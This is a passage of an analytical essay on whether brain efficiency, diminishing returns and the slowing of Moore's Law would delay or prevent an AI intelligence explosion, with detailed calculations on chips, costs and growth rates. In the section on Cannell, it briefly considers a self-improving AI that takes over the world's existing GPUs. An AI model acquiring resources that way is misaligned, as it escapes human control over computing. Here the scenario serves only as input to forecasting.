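Producing that software also takes computing power, because developers train AI systems by running them many times. In an example from Carlsmith, the network ResNet-152 takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. People seem to need much less computing to learn. As Byrnes points out, a person can become a competent engineer by age 20, which takes only about 20 times the computing that the engineer's brain does in a year of work. Until AI systems can learn with as little computing, a computer that can run a human-level mind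 may be far too small to train one.

### Cannell's case that the brain is already efficient

Yudkowsky argues that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows, so a machine could do the same work with far less energy. He uses this to support "foom", a scenario in which an AI goes from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on AI and neuroscience, disagrees in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

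Cannell's main idea is that the brain is close to Pareto-efficient. A design is Pareto-efficient if nobody can improve it in one respect, such as energy use, without making it worse in another, such as size or speed. Cannell accepts that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit, just as a good car is far from the speed of light.

Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Making this a million times more efficient would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, about 35 times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But a switch that almost never fails needs about 90 times the limit, and a synaptic operation involves more than one bit. A machine that erases information therefore could not reliably achieve a millionfold improvement. Cannell thinks a fully reversible computer probably could,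 but it would have to be enormous, do a huge amount of error correction or use exotic materials.

Cannell expects no sudden jump from better hardware. New GPUs take months or years to reach the market, and he thinks nanotechnology is mostly unrealistic because living cells are already about as good as tiny machines get. An AI trying to improve quickly would therefore have to take over existing GPUs. When GPT-4 was among the largest models, Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which could together perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He put the training of a human-level AI at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumed that each further level takes ten times more compute than the last. At the high end, the AI could not get even one level above human in a week. At the low end, Cannell says it could gain "perhaps 3 levels", but his own figures allow only two, since the third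 would take 10²⁷ FLOP, or about ten days. The stock of GPUs grows every year, which shortens these times, but he thinks the AI would then also face a more capable civilisation.

Cannell's earlier essay "Brain Efficiency" claimed that the brain is at the physical frontier for speed, energy and memory bandwidth. Gietelink Oldenziel calls these claims "radical" in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

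One reply concerns the energy the brain spends on its wiring. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal, uses energy in proportion to its length, but Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for moving a bit from one place to another. Byrnes, replying to a different forecaster, notes that a typical signal in the cortex gives off 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT of heat, and he doubts the brain does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work for each one. So the brain's energy use is poor evidence of the minimum its computation needs. Cannell's best answer is that every practical wire has drawbacks. He accepts that optical connections can be reversible, but says optical computers are enormous.

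Whether chips can overtake the brain also depends on how many GPU operations it takes to match one synaptic operation. Cannell suggests that the brain's 10¹⁴ operations per second equal perhaps 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on a GPU, because the brain skips most of the work that a GPU does anyway. On that estimate, the brain achieves 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, very near the limit for 8-bit operations on present transistors, which supports Cannell. If Byrnes is right that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough, today's chips already match the brain's efficiency and could become about a hundred times more efficient.

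Reversible computing could go further. The drawbacks Cannell lists would matter less in a data centre, which has room for many slow chips, than in an animal. But test chips are still so primitive that reversible computing cannot plausibly produce a jump within days.

The brain's small power budget is a bigger problem for treating Cannell's argument as a general limit on AI. Evolution had to make a brain that food could power and that fitted inside a skull. A one-megawatt machine uses as much power as 50,000 brains, so even at the brain's efficiency it would have 50,000 times the computing power. A machine that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would need about $2 of electricity an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But people have to build such machines, along with their chip factories and power stations. Cannell therefore has a good case against an explosion that takes days,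 but a much weaker one against growth over years or decades, which is all Chalmers's argument requires.

### Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹

Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, argued that a Singularity this century is unlikely because the brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He started from evidence that dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, do some computing of their own. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a whole convolutional network, the type of neural network then used to recognise images. His total is the product

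8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹.

The first two numbers are how many neurons the brain has and how often each one fires per second. The first bracket stands for 10,000 synapses over five time steps, and the second for five branches on each of 50 dendrites, also over five time steps. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out learning and most of the chemistry inside the cell.

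The product is too large because it counts every combination of a synapse and a branch, though most synapses are far from most branches. A computer could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the 250 branches, which takes about 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of comparing five past moments with five others. These two changes reduce the total to about 2 × 10¹⁷. Using Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 firings a second instead of 200 lowers the total to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, in line with the other estimates.

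The brain's power supply gives another reason to doubt Dettmers's estimate. On the brain's 20 watts, even a machine at Forethought's limit would manage only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, less than Dettmers's lower bound of 10²¹. A reader's comment on the essay makes a similar point. If the estimate is right, either the brain erases very little information as it computes, or simulating it in FLOP is a very inefficient way to do what it does. However, Carlsmith notes that a neural-network model of a single neuron, published in 2020, could also suggest about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

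Dettmers rejected the idea that better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed for intelligence. He argued that brains use so many calories that evolution must have optimised them thoroughly. This is a fair argument that brains use energy efficiently, but a much weaker one that they use FLOP efficiently, because there was no evolutionary pressure to minimise FLOP.

He then compared his figure with Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer at the time, which reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test meant to reflect practical work. Computing power would have to double 21 times to close the gap. He expected this to happen by 2037 under Moore's Law, by 2053 with a doubling every 1.8 years, or by 2078 with one every three years, the rate at which the networks connecting processors were improving. The 2037 date is a mistake, because it requires a doubling about every year. With Moore's two-year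 doubling, the date would be 2057.

Even if Dettmers is right that the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, a machine can use far more than the brain's 20 watts. Chips that perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule need 100 megawatts to match that speed, which a large data centre can supply. This assumes peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and the slow memory and networks that Dettmers emphasised would reduce it, perhaps severely. But his estimate no longer supports a delay of a century.

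### Roberts's black hole

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts considers how far a self-improving AI could expand by adding hardware. When he wrote, the supercomputers that trained leading models cost about $100 million, and he assumed that each generation costs ten times as much as the last. On that assumption, companies could pay for two or three more generations, and about five would use up the world's economic output. He also cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat causes errors.

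If an AI overcame all of that and turned whole planets into GPUs, gravity would eventually stop it. Roberts calculates that roughly 10³⁷ GPU servers would collapse into a black hole. The size and weight he gives for an eight-GPU server imply a limit of about 2 × 10³⁶ servers, or 2 × 10³⁷ GPUs, with a mass of about 150 million Suns.

Roberts assumes only that investments in intelligence compound exponentially, and concludes, "This cycle will stop." He doesn't say how fast a system must grow to count as an intelligence explosion. By his figures, GPT-4's training took around 10⁴ GPUs, so the black hole limit is about 110 doublings away. In practice, that limit rules out only endless growth. Roberts thinks physical limits matter to people who imagine an infinitely powerful god, but probably don't matter in practice to people who see AI as a new technology, even an extremely transformative one.

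His tenfold steps in cost are more relevant, because they would end the growth after about five generations. But he does not say how much more capable each generation would be, or account for computing getting cheaper. If prices fell as fast as energy use per operation, the 200-fold headroom would pay for a little over two more generations.

### Diminishing returns

More computing power may not bring a proportionate gain in ability. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that science faces a "complexity brake". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, this means that the more people understand, the harder the next level is to understand.

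The writer Ramez Naam made a more mathematical argument, which Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes and criticises. Naam points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still struggle to model molecules, because the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the molecule. For some problems it grows exponentially. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the exact shortest round trip through a set of cities. The table shows how much larger a problem a faster computer can solve in the same time.

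| How the work grows | With 200 times the computing | With 3 million times |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 200 times larger | 3 million times larger |
| With the square of size | 14 times | 1,700 times |
| With the cube of size | 6 times | 140 times |
| Doubles with each added element | 7 more elements | 21 more elements |

In the last row, the entire distance to Landauer's limit buys 21 more elements. If intelligence were like that, physical headroom would hardly matter.

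Naam applied the same reasoning to AI design. He wrote that if the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. By doing twice the work its makers did, the AI could design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own intelligence. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and have a successor 100% as intelligent.

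A better version lets the work accumulate. Suppose reaching intelligence I takes Iᵖ units of work in total, and a machine with computing power C does C × I units a year. Then

dI/dt = C × I²⁻ᵖ/p.

With constant computing power, intelligence grows exponentially if p = 1, linearly if p = 2, and ever more slowly if p = 3. Naam is therefore right that even a moderate increase in difficulty prevents a runaway, but intelligence still grows without limit. If computing power doubles every two years, growth becomes exponential again, and intelligence eventually doubles every two years if p = 2 and every four years if p = 3. So the harder the design problem, the more the Singularity argument depends on computing power continuing to grow.

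Gwern mainly replies that Naam's argument depends on a chain of assumptions, each of which is doubtful. Exponential difficulty usually applies to exact answers in the worst case, while practical work can use approximations. Researchers have exactly solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. Complexity theory also doesn't account for how fast a particular machine runs, and an AI could acquire more machines.

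Small advantages can have large effects. The chess program Komodo had a rating of 3,358 in 2016, while the best human rating ever was about 2,882. At that difference, Komodo would be expected to score 94% per game. Gwern treats this score as the chance of winning a game, ignoring draws, and calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. He also notes that humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and have transformed the planet, even if each extra neuron added less than the one before. That comparison is weaker because humans also have language and hands.

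A Singularity might not require an AI smarter than a person. Developers could copy a human-level AI onto every available computer, and Gwern thinks millions or billions of such minds would amount to a Singularity by themselves. Running 40 brains on 20 watts would be efficient enough for that, and running a fifth of a brain on the same power might be too, if electricity is cheap.

These replies work better against the claim that AI will have small effects than against Naam's claim about self-improvement. In chess, trading or war, a slight edge over a rival can decide the whole contest. But having slower rivals doesn't make it easier to design a better AI. An AI could therefore outcompete people easily and still find each successor harder to build than the last.

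## Measuring how much Moore's Law has slowed

The forecasts of how long chips can keep improving all depend on an assumed rate, such as 29% a year for energy efficiency. Critics who say Moore's Law is slowing dispute that rate, but they rarely say which quantity they mean. People have used "Moore's Law" for at least five quantities that improved together for decades but have since diverged.

| Quantity | Earlier rate | When it changed | Recent rate |
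|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | Doubled every 2 years | Mid-2010s | Doubles in 4 to 10 years |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every 2 years | 2004 | Rises 2% to 3% a year |
| Operations per joule | Doubled every 1.6 years | About 2000 | Doubles every 2 to 3 years |
| Cost per transistor | Halved about every 2 years | Early 2010s | Roughly flat, possibly rising |
| Computing speed per dollar (AI chips) | Doubled every 2.1 years | No clear slowdown | Doubles every 1.7 to 2.6 years |

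Depending on the row, somebody can truthfully say that Moore's Law ended twenty years ago or that it is still going.

### Transistor density

Density is the closest of the five to the usual form of Moore's Law. The slowdown in density growth became obvious at Intel, which introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014 but did not make chips in large volumes with its next process, 10-nanometre, until 2019.

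TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced chips, has kept a steadier schedule, but its gains in density have become smaller. It advertises 1.6 times as many logic transistors per unit of area for its main 3-nanometre process as for its 5-nanometre process of 2020. For a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits, the gain is only about 1.3 times. The 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, adds another factor of 1.15. Density for this mixture has therefore risen 1.5 times in five and a half years, and at that pace it takes more than nine years to double. For its next full step, due in 2028, TSMC promises about 20% more logic density. According to the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, flat transistors will stop shrinking around the end of the decade, after which further gains in density would have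 to come from stacking them.

Memory is the main reason that whole chips have gained less than their logic. The fast memory on a processor, called SRAM, stores each bit in six transistors that have to be closely matched. Very small transistors differ by chance, and if they differ too much, the cell loses its bit or returns the wrong one. Designers can also shrink logic by rearranging it, but for decades they have packed SRAM cells as tightly as manufacturing rules allow. An SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5-nanometre process and its main 3-nanometre process.

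Suppose half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM. If the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and the SRAM stays the same, the chip shrinks to 81% of its old area, which makes it 1.23 times as dense overall. The chip could never shrink below half its original area, however dense the logic became.

The separate chips used for a computer's main memory, called DRAM, have a similar problem. They store each bit as a small electric charge that must stay large enough to detect, so manufacturers have had to make the part that holds the charge taller as they made it narrower.

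### Dennard scaling and clock speed

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower its voltage by the same factor.

- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of the area, so κ² times as many fit on the chip.
- Its capacitance C falls by κ and it switches κ times faster, so the clock frequency f can rise by κ.
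- Its power, which is roughly CV²f, falls by κ².

Power and area per transistor fall by the same factor, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. With κ = 1.4, each generation had twice as many transistors running 40% faster, with no extra heat. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 25 megahertz in 1989 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years.

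Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current. A transistor is off when its gate voltage is below a threshold, but a little current still leaks through. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can make the leakage up to ten times larger. By the mid-2000s, leakage was already a large part of a processor's power, and designers could not keep lowering the threshold, so the supply voltage stayed at around one volt. If it had kept falling by a factor of 1.4 per generation from 1.2 volts, it would have reached 0.16 volts after six generations, below the 0.2 volts that Markov considered the practical minimum.

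If the voltage stays constant, each generation that shrinks transistors and raises the clock speed by a factor of 1.4 doubles the heat per square millimetre. After five such generations, a 100-watt chip would give off 3,200 watts from the same area. Even without an increase in clock speed, it would give off about 540 watts. Chipmakers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more processor cores. The fastest desktop chips of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, an average gain of under 3% a year since 2004.

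The speed-doubling argument assumed that each new generation of computers would make an AI think twice as fast. Clock speeds had stopped doubling with each generation before modern AI existed. AI kept improving because neural networks consist largely of multiplications that many cores can do at once. Parallel hardware can run more copies of an AI, but it can run one copy faster only to the extent that the work can be split among cores.

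### Operations per joule

From the 1940s until about 2000, the number of operations a computer could do per joule doubled roughly every 1.6 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. The trend slowed when Dennard scaling ended, because chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, and that had been the most effective way to save energy.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the energy efficiency of AI chips released since 2010 doubled every 3.0 years, measured in 32-bit operations. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) used the 16-bit operations that AI developers rely on, and found that the best chips doubled their efficiency every two years. The difference comes largely from tensor cores, which a 32-bit measure leaves out.

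The newest Nvidia chips have not kept up the 40% pace. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The GB200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per second on up to 1,200 watts, or 2.1 × 10¹² per joule. That is 1.5 times the H100's efficiency, and no better than the figure Epoch AI reported for Meta's in-house MTIA chip in 2024.

### Cost per transistor and computing per dollar

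Moore's original paper was about the cost of components, so cost per transistor is arguably the fairest test of his law. This cost fell by about half every two years while density doubled at little extra cost. It has hardly fallen since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s, because smaller transistors need more manufacturing steps and much more expensive machines.

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but trade-press estimates put a finished wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, at roughly $17,000 for the 5-nanometre process, $20,000 for 3-nanometre and $30,000 for 2-nanometre. Divided by the density gains for a typical chip, these prices imply that a transistor became about 10% cheaper from 5 to 3 nanometres and 30% more expensive from 3 to 2. The estimates are rough, and prices usually fall as a process matures, but neither figure is close to a halving of the price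 per transistor.

Computing has still kept getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, the 32-bit speed that a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years for AI chips. Epoch AI later put the gain for leading AI chips at 30% a year. Its most recent analysis found growth of 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, weighting 24 kinds of chip by how much buyers spent on each. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which computing per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Because the three years of data include only one such switch, 49% could easily be too high or too low as a long-run rate. Epoch AI's own range is 36% to 66%.

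Expensive transistors have had so little effect because silicon is a small part of an AI chip's price. A wafer holds about 60 chips as large as an H100, so at $17,000 a wafer, the silicon for each one costs less than $300, before allowing for defects. Buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. Most of the rest pays for memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a seller's margin like Nvidia's. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper for several years even if chips did not improve, but only until sellers had no margin left to cut.

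### Splitting the gain between chip generations

Chipmakers quote gains that mix several kinds of progress, and some of those can go on longer than others. To separate them:

1. Find the quoted speeds and the number format of each.
2. Divide out the change in format.
3. Split what remains into more silicon, more transistors per square millimetre and more work per transistor.
4. Divide the same gain by the increase in power, which gives the gain in operations per joule.
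5. Divide it by the increase in price.

The table does this for Nvidia's A100 (2020), H100 (2022) and GB200 (2024). The speeds and other specifications come from Nvidia, and the price ratios are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for chips on sale at the same time. The GB200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, with an estimated total area of 1,600 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100.

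| Factor | A100 to H100 | H100 to GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Quoted gain in the smallest floating-point format** | **6.3** | **5.1** |
| Smaller number format (16 to 8 bits, then 8 to 4) | 2 | 2 |
| **Gain in 16-bit speed** | **3.2** | **2.5** |
| More silicon | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| More transistors per square millimetre | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| More operations per transistor per second | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Increase in power | 1.75 | 1.7 |
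| 16-bit operations per joule | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Increase in price | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit operations per dollar | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The silicon, density and work-per-transistor factors multiply to give the gain in 16-bit speed. The product of the power and efficiency factors is that same gain, so multiplying all five together would count it twice.

The H100 was faster than the A100, though no bigger, because its transistors were denser, its clock was 30% faster and each processing unit did twice as much work per cycle. The GB200 did no more work per transistor than the H100. Its extra speed came from having 2.6 times as many transistors, mainly because it used twice as much silicon.

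Over both steps, the quoted speed rose 32-fold, while 16-bit operations per dollar rose only 2.2-fold. Energy efficiency rose 2.7-fold in four years, or 28% a year, close to the 29% used earlier to estimate how long the headroom will last. Transistor density doubled, which should have taken two years at Moore's pace.

A common mistake is to compare chip speeds measured with different number formats or under different conditions. Nvidia's headline speed for the GB200, 20 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, is 20 times the H100's 16-bit speed, but it applies to 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they are zeros. Without that assumption, the gain falls to 10 times, and using 16-bit numbers for both chips reduces it further to 2.5 times.

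### How much smaller number formats are worth

Smaller formats save time and money if the AI works as well with less precise numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers lowered its scores on two tests by one point each and raised its score on a third by two points. The company also claims a gain of 1.9 times in training and up to 3 times in running a model, but all of these figures are the vendor's own.

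A test by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, separates the effect of the format from that of the rest of the hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that a GB200 processed 26,156 input tokens (pieces of text) a second, 3.8 times as many as an H100 in the group's earlier work. With the older, larger formats, the GB200 processed 18,471. It generated 13,386 output tokens a second, 4.8 times as many as the H100, and 9,087 with the older formats.

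The smaller formats therefore contributed a factor of 1.4 for input and 1.5 for output, less than the factor of 2 expected from the specifications. The remaining gains are 2.7-fold for input and 3.3-fold for output, more than the 2.5-fold gain in 16-bit speed. Faster memory, better links between chips and improvements to SGLang probably account for much of the difference. With the older formats, and after correcting for the GB200's higher price, a dollar buys about 1.9 times as much input processing and 2.3 times as much output, slightly better than the 1.8 in the table.

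Gains from shorter number formats can't continue for long, however, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it is a single bit. In the 2023 study by Epoch AI, chips ran on average 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers on tensor cores as the same chips did with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Speed at a fixed format doubled every 2.3 years, so that speedup equalled about eight and a half years of normal progress.

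### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

Tim Dettmers, who also made the high estimate of the brain's computing power, made the strongest recent case that hardware progress is over in his December 2025 post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He wrote that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and attributed later gains to features that can be added only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving data within the chip, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He wrote that his own research on number formats shows that going further only trades one drawback for another. He expected improvements in how chips are combined into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

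Dettmers bases his physical argument on the need to move data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers it uses must still come from memory, and larger memories are slower because they are further away. He says that memory already takes up almost all of a chip's area, and that a chip with far more arithmetic units would be useless because memory could not supply them with data.

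Dettmers argued that each equal step in a model's ability takes several times as much computing as the last. When GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could pay for those steps with roughly steady spending. Without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially, and he thought that left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that developers use existing chips inefficiently (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Large training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and running a finished model often achieves less than 10%. Fu also called models a "lagging indicator" of hardware, because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, before the largest Blackwell clusters were ready. His company rents out GPUs, so it has a financial interest in the answer,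 but anyone who trains models can check the utilisation figures.

The record since 2018 does not support a peak. Nvidia's chips already had the first three features on Dettmers's list by 2017. In Epoch AI's speed data, the P100 ran 16-bit numbers at twice its 32-bit speed in 2016, and the V100 had tensor cores in 2017. Both chips also used high-bandwidth memory. From the V100 to the B300 of August 2025, 16-bit tensor speed rose from 1.2 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 21-fold gain in eight years, or 45% a year. The V100 already had the 16-bit format and the tensor cores, so this gain did not come from introducing them. The 32-bit speed without tensor cores rose only fivefold, or 22% a year.

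Dettmers's claim was about cost, though, and prices rose too. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300, which contains the same GPU as the B300, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation. The V100 cost more than the P100, so 16-bit speed per dollar didn't plateau between the V100 and the GB300 but rose more than 3.8-fold, or more than 18% a year.

Epoch AI's 49% a year is a more direct test, because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. Halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves that score unchanged, so ordinary gains from smaller formats do not count. The GB300 is an exception, since it runs 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones. Counting only its 16-bit speed lowers its score per dollar from 2.33 times the H100's to about 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76. With that change, growth between the first and last quarters of the data falls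 from 40% a year to 31%. (The 49% comes from a trend line through all twelve quarters.)

Dettmers was wrong about 2018, but his description fits the GB300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, rather well. It was no faster than the GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic, used more power and gave less 16-bit performance per dollar, though it had more memory. If later chips follow the same pattern, growth will fall sharply. We cannot use sales figures that end in 2025 to test his prediction that no significant improvements are left.

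Fu's reply doesn't settle this either, because the gain from better utilisation is limited. Going from 20% to an unattainable 100% would be a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, which is about five years of progress at the rate in Epoch AI's 2023 study. Memory limits may also put some of the unused speed out of reach, as Dettmers argues. The 2023 study found that memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years while computing speed doubled every 2.3. After ten years at those rates, a chip has to use each number it fetches nearly four times as often to stay equally busy. Better software can help with this, as Fu says, but time spent waiting for memory is also evidence for Dettmers's argument.

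Leading models continued to improve through 2026, as Fu expected. That doesn't refute Dettmers, because his "one, maybe two" years last until December 2027, and developers can improve models by spending more. The price of a given ability is therefore a better guide than the best score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year. Hardware that improves by 49% a year explains between a sixth and a quarter of that fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from better software and from economic forces such as competition, so a plateau in hardware would slow this trend much less than Dettmers's argument implies.

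Dettmers also accepts that AI is useful. In a January 2026 post about automating his own work, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He debated Fu on a podcast the same month. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that agents could now help write the specialised GPU software that would raise utilisation.

### The memory shortage of 2026

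The price of DRAM began to rise in late 2025 and more than doubled within months. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers beside the processor. It takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM. As manufacturers switched production to high-bandwidth memory, ordinary DRAM became scarce, and makers of personal computers and servers raised their prices.

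The shortage has therefore made some computing more expensive, but its effect on the price of AI computing is less clear. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025 and uses a single price for most chips over the whole period, so it would not show a later increase. Large buyers of high-bandwidth memory also tend to sign contracts well in advance, which delays the effect of a price rise.

If memory makes up a fifth of an AI chip's price and doubles in cost, the chip becomes 20% more expensive, assuming the seller passes on the whole increase. Buyers then lose about five and a half months of progress if computing per dollar otherwise grows by 49% a year, or eight months if it grows by 31%.

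That loss happens once, and it reverses if memory prices come down. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, which usually takes two or three years, and past memory shortages have ended in gluts. But a technical slowdown lowers the growth rate, so the loss gets bigger every year. If growth fell permanently from 49% to 31% a year, a dollar would buy about a quarter less computing after two years than it otherwise would have, and about 72% less after ten.

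The slow improvement of DRAM has made the shortage worse. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the memory on AI chips doubled only every four years. When manufacturers can't fit many more bits on each wafer, they need more wafers, and so more factories, to meet rising demand.

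## Calculating whether a slowdown delays the Singularity or prevents it

Growth at a lower steady rate, such as 31% a year instead of 49%, still passes every threshold eventually. Total growth can stay below a threshold only if the rate keeps falling. A critic who says that the slowdown prevents the Singularity therefore has to show that the rate will keep falling and estimate how much total growth that allows. A defender who says that the slowdown only delays the Singularity has to explain why the new rate will last.

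### A lower rate or a falling one

The calculation is easiest in doublings. A 1,000-fold gain is 9.97 doublings. Growth of 40% a year equals 0.485 doublings a year, so the gain takes 20.5 years. At 20% a year, it takes 38 years.

Now suppose growth starts at 0.485 doublings a year and that rate loses a tenth of its value every year. The yearly gains are 0.485, 0.437, 0.393 and so on, and they add up to only 4.85 doublings, or a factor of 29, however long anyone waits. In general,

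most doublings still to come = r/d,

where r is the number of doublings in the first year and d is the fraction of the rate lost each year. (Cutting the percentage itself by a tenth, to 36%, then 32.4% and so on, gives a limit of 38 times instead of 29.)

| Growth in the first year | Rate lost each year | Largest possible gain | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | No limit | 20.5 |
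| 20% | None | No limit | 38 |
| 40% | 4% | 4,500 times | 42 |
| 40% | 10% | 29 times | Never |
| 49% | 10% | 54 times | Never |

If growth starts at 40% a year, a 1,000-fold gain never happens if the growth rate loses more than 4.9% of its value each year. For a millionfold gain, the limit is 2.4%. Because the result depends on the threshold, a defender of the Singularity argument has to say how much more computing it needs before anyone can apply the test.

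A quantity can grow without limit even as its percentage growth rate falls. For example, one that adds 40% of its starting value every year becomes 1,000 times as large after about 2,500 years. That is too long to count as a mere delay, so it makes sense to set a deadline as well as a threshold.

Whether chip progress is slowing depends on the measure. Growth in transistor density fell from 0.5 doublings a year before the mid-2010s to about 0.11 at TSMC since 2020. Over nine years, that is a 16% fall in the growth rate each year. If the rate kept falling at that pace, density would level off at about 1.6 times its current level. But we can't tell from two readings whether growth is sliding towards zero or has dropped once to a new steady rate. Growth in computing per dollar, the measure that matters to somebody paying for AI, shows no clear decline.

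### Better chips and bigger budgets

AI developers can get more computing power from better chips or from bigger budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, reports that the computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. It also reports that chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Multiplying the growth in cost by this improvement gives 5.2, which is close to the 5-fold total even though the figures cover different periods.

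| What keeps growing | Growth in training compute per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and spending | 5 times | 4.3 |
| Spending only | 3.4 times | 5.7 |
| Chips only, at 49% a year | 1.49 times | 17 |
| Chips only, at 40% a year | 1.4 times | 20.5 |

If every chipmaker stopped improving its products tomorrow but budgets kept growing, the 1,000-fold gain would arrive about 17 months late. If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving, it would arrive about 13 years late. If chips had instead been improving by 40% a year, the gain would take 5.4 years without further chip improvements, a delay of 13 months.

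The reason is that the two rates add up when measured in doublings. While budgets grow, chips supply about a quarter of the doublings and spending the rest. Suppose chip progress halves, so that performance per dollar takes 3.5 years to double instead of 1.7. The 1,000-fold gain then takes 4.9 years instead of 4.3 while budgets grow. Once budgets are flat, all the doublings must come from chips, so the same gain takes 35 years instead of 17.

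The split depends on the spending figure. An older Epoch AI estimate had training costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, chips supply nearly a third of the growth, and the gain would take 7.9 years without them.

Developers spend bigger budgets both on more chips and on running them for longer. Epoch AI found that, for models since 2018, each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, and developers used 1.69 times as many of them and trained for 1.53 times as long. Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a run that is too long achieves less than one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

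Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If it stopped growing, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers bought more chips to make up the difference. This slowdown would have nothing to do with Moore's Law, but it would be as large as if chips that had been improving by 40% a year stopped improving.

Better software is a third source of growth. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies all three together to get "effective compute", which it conservatively estimates is growing tenfold a year.

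### How long budgets can keep growing

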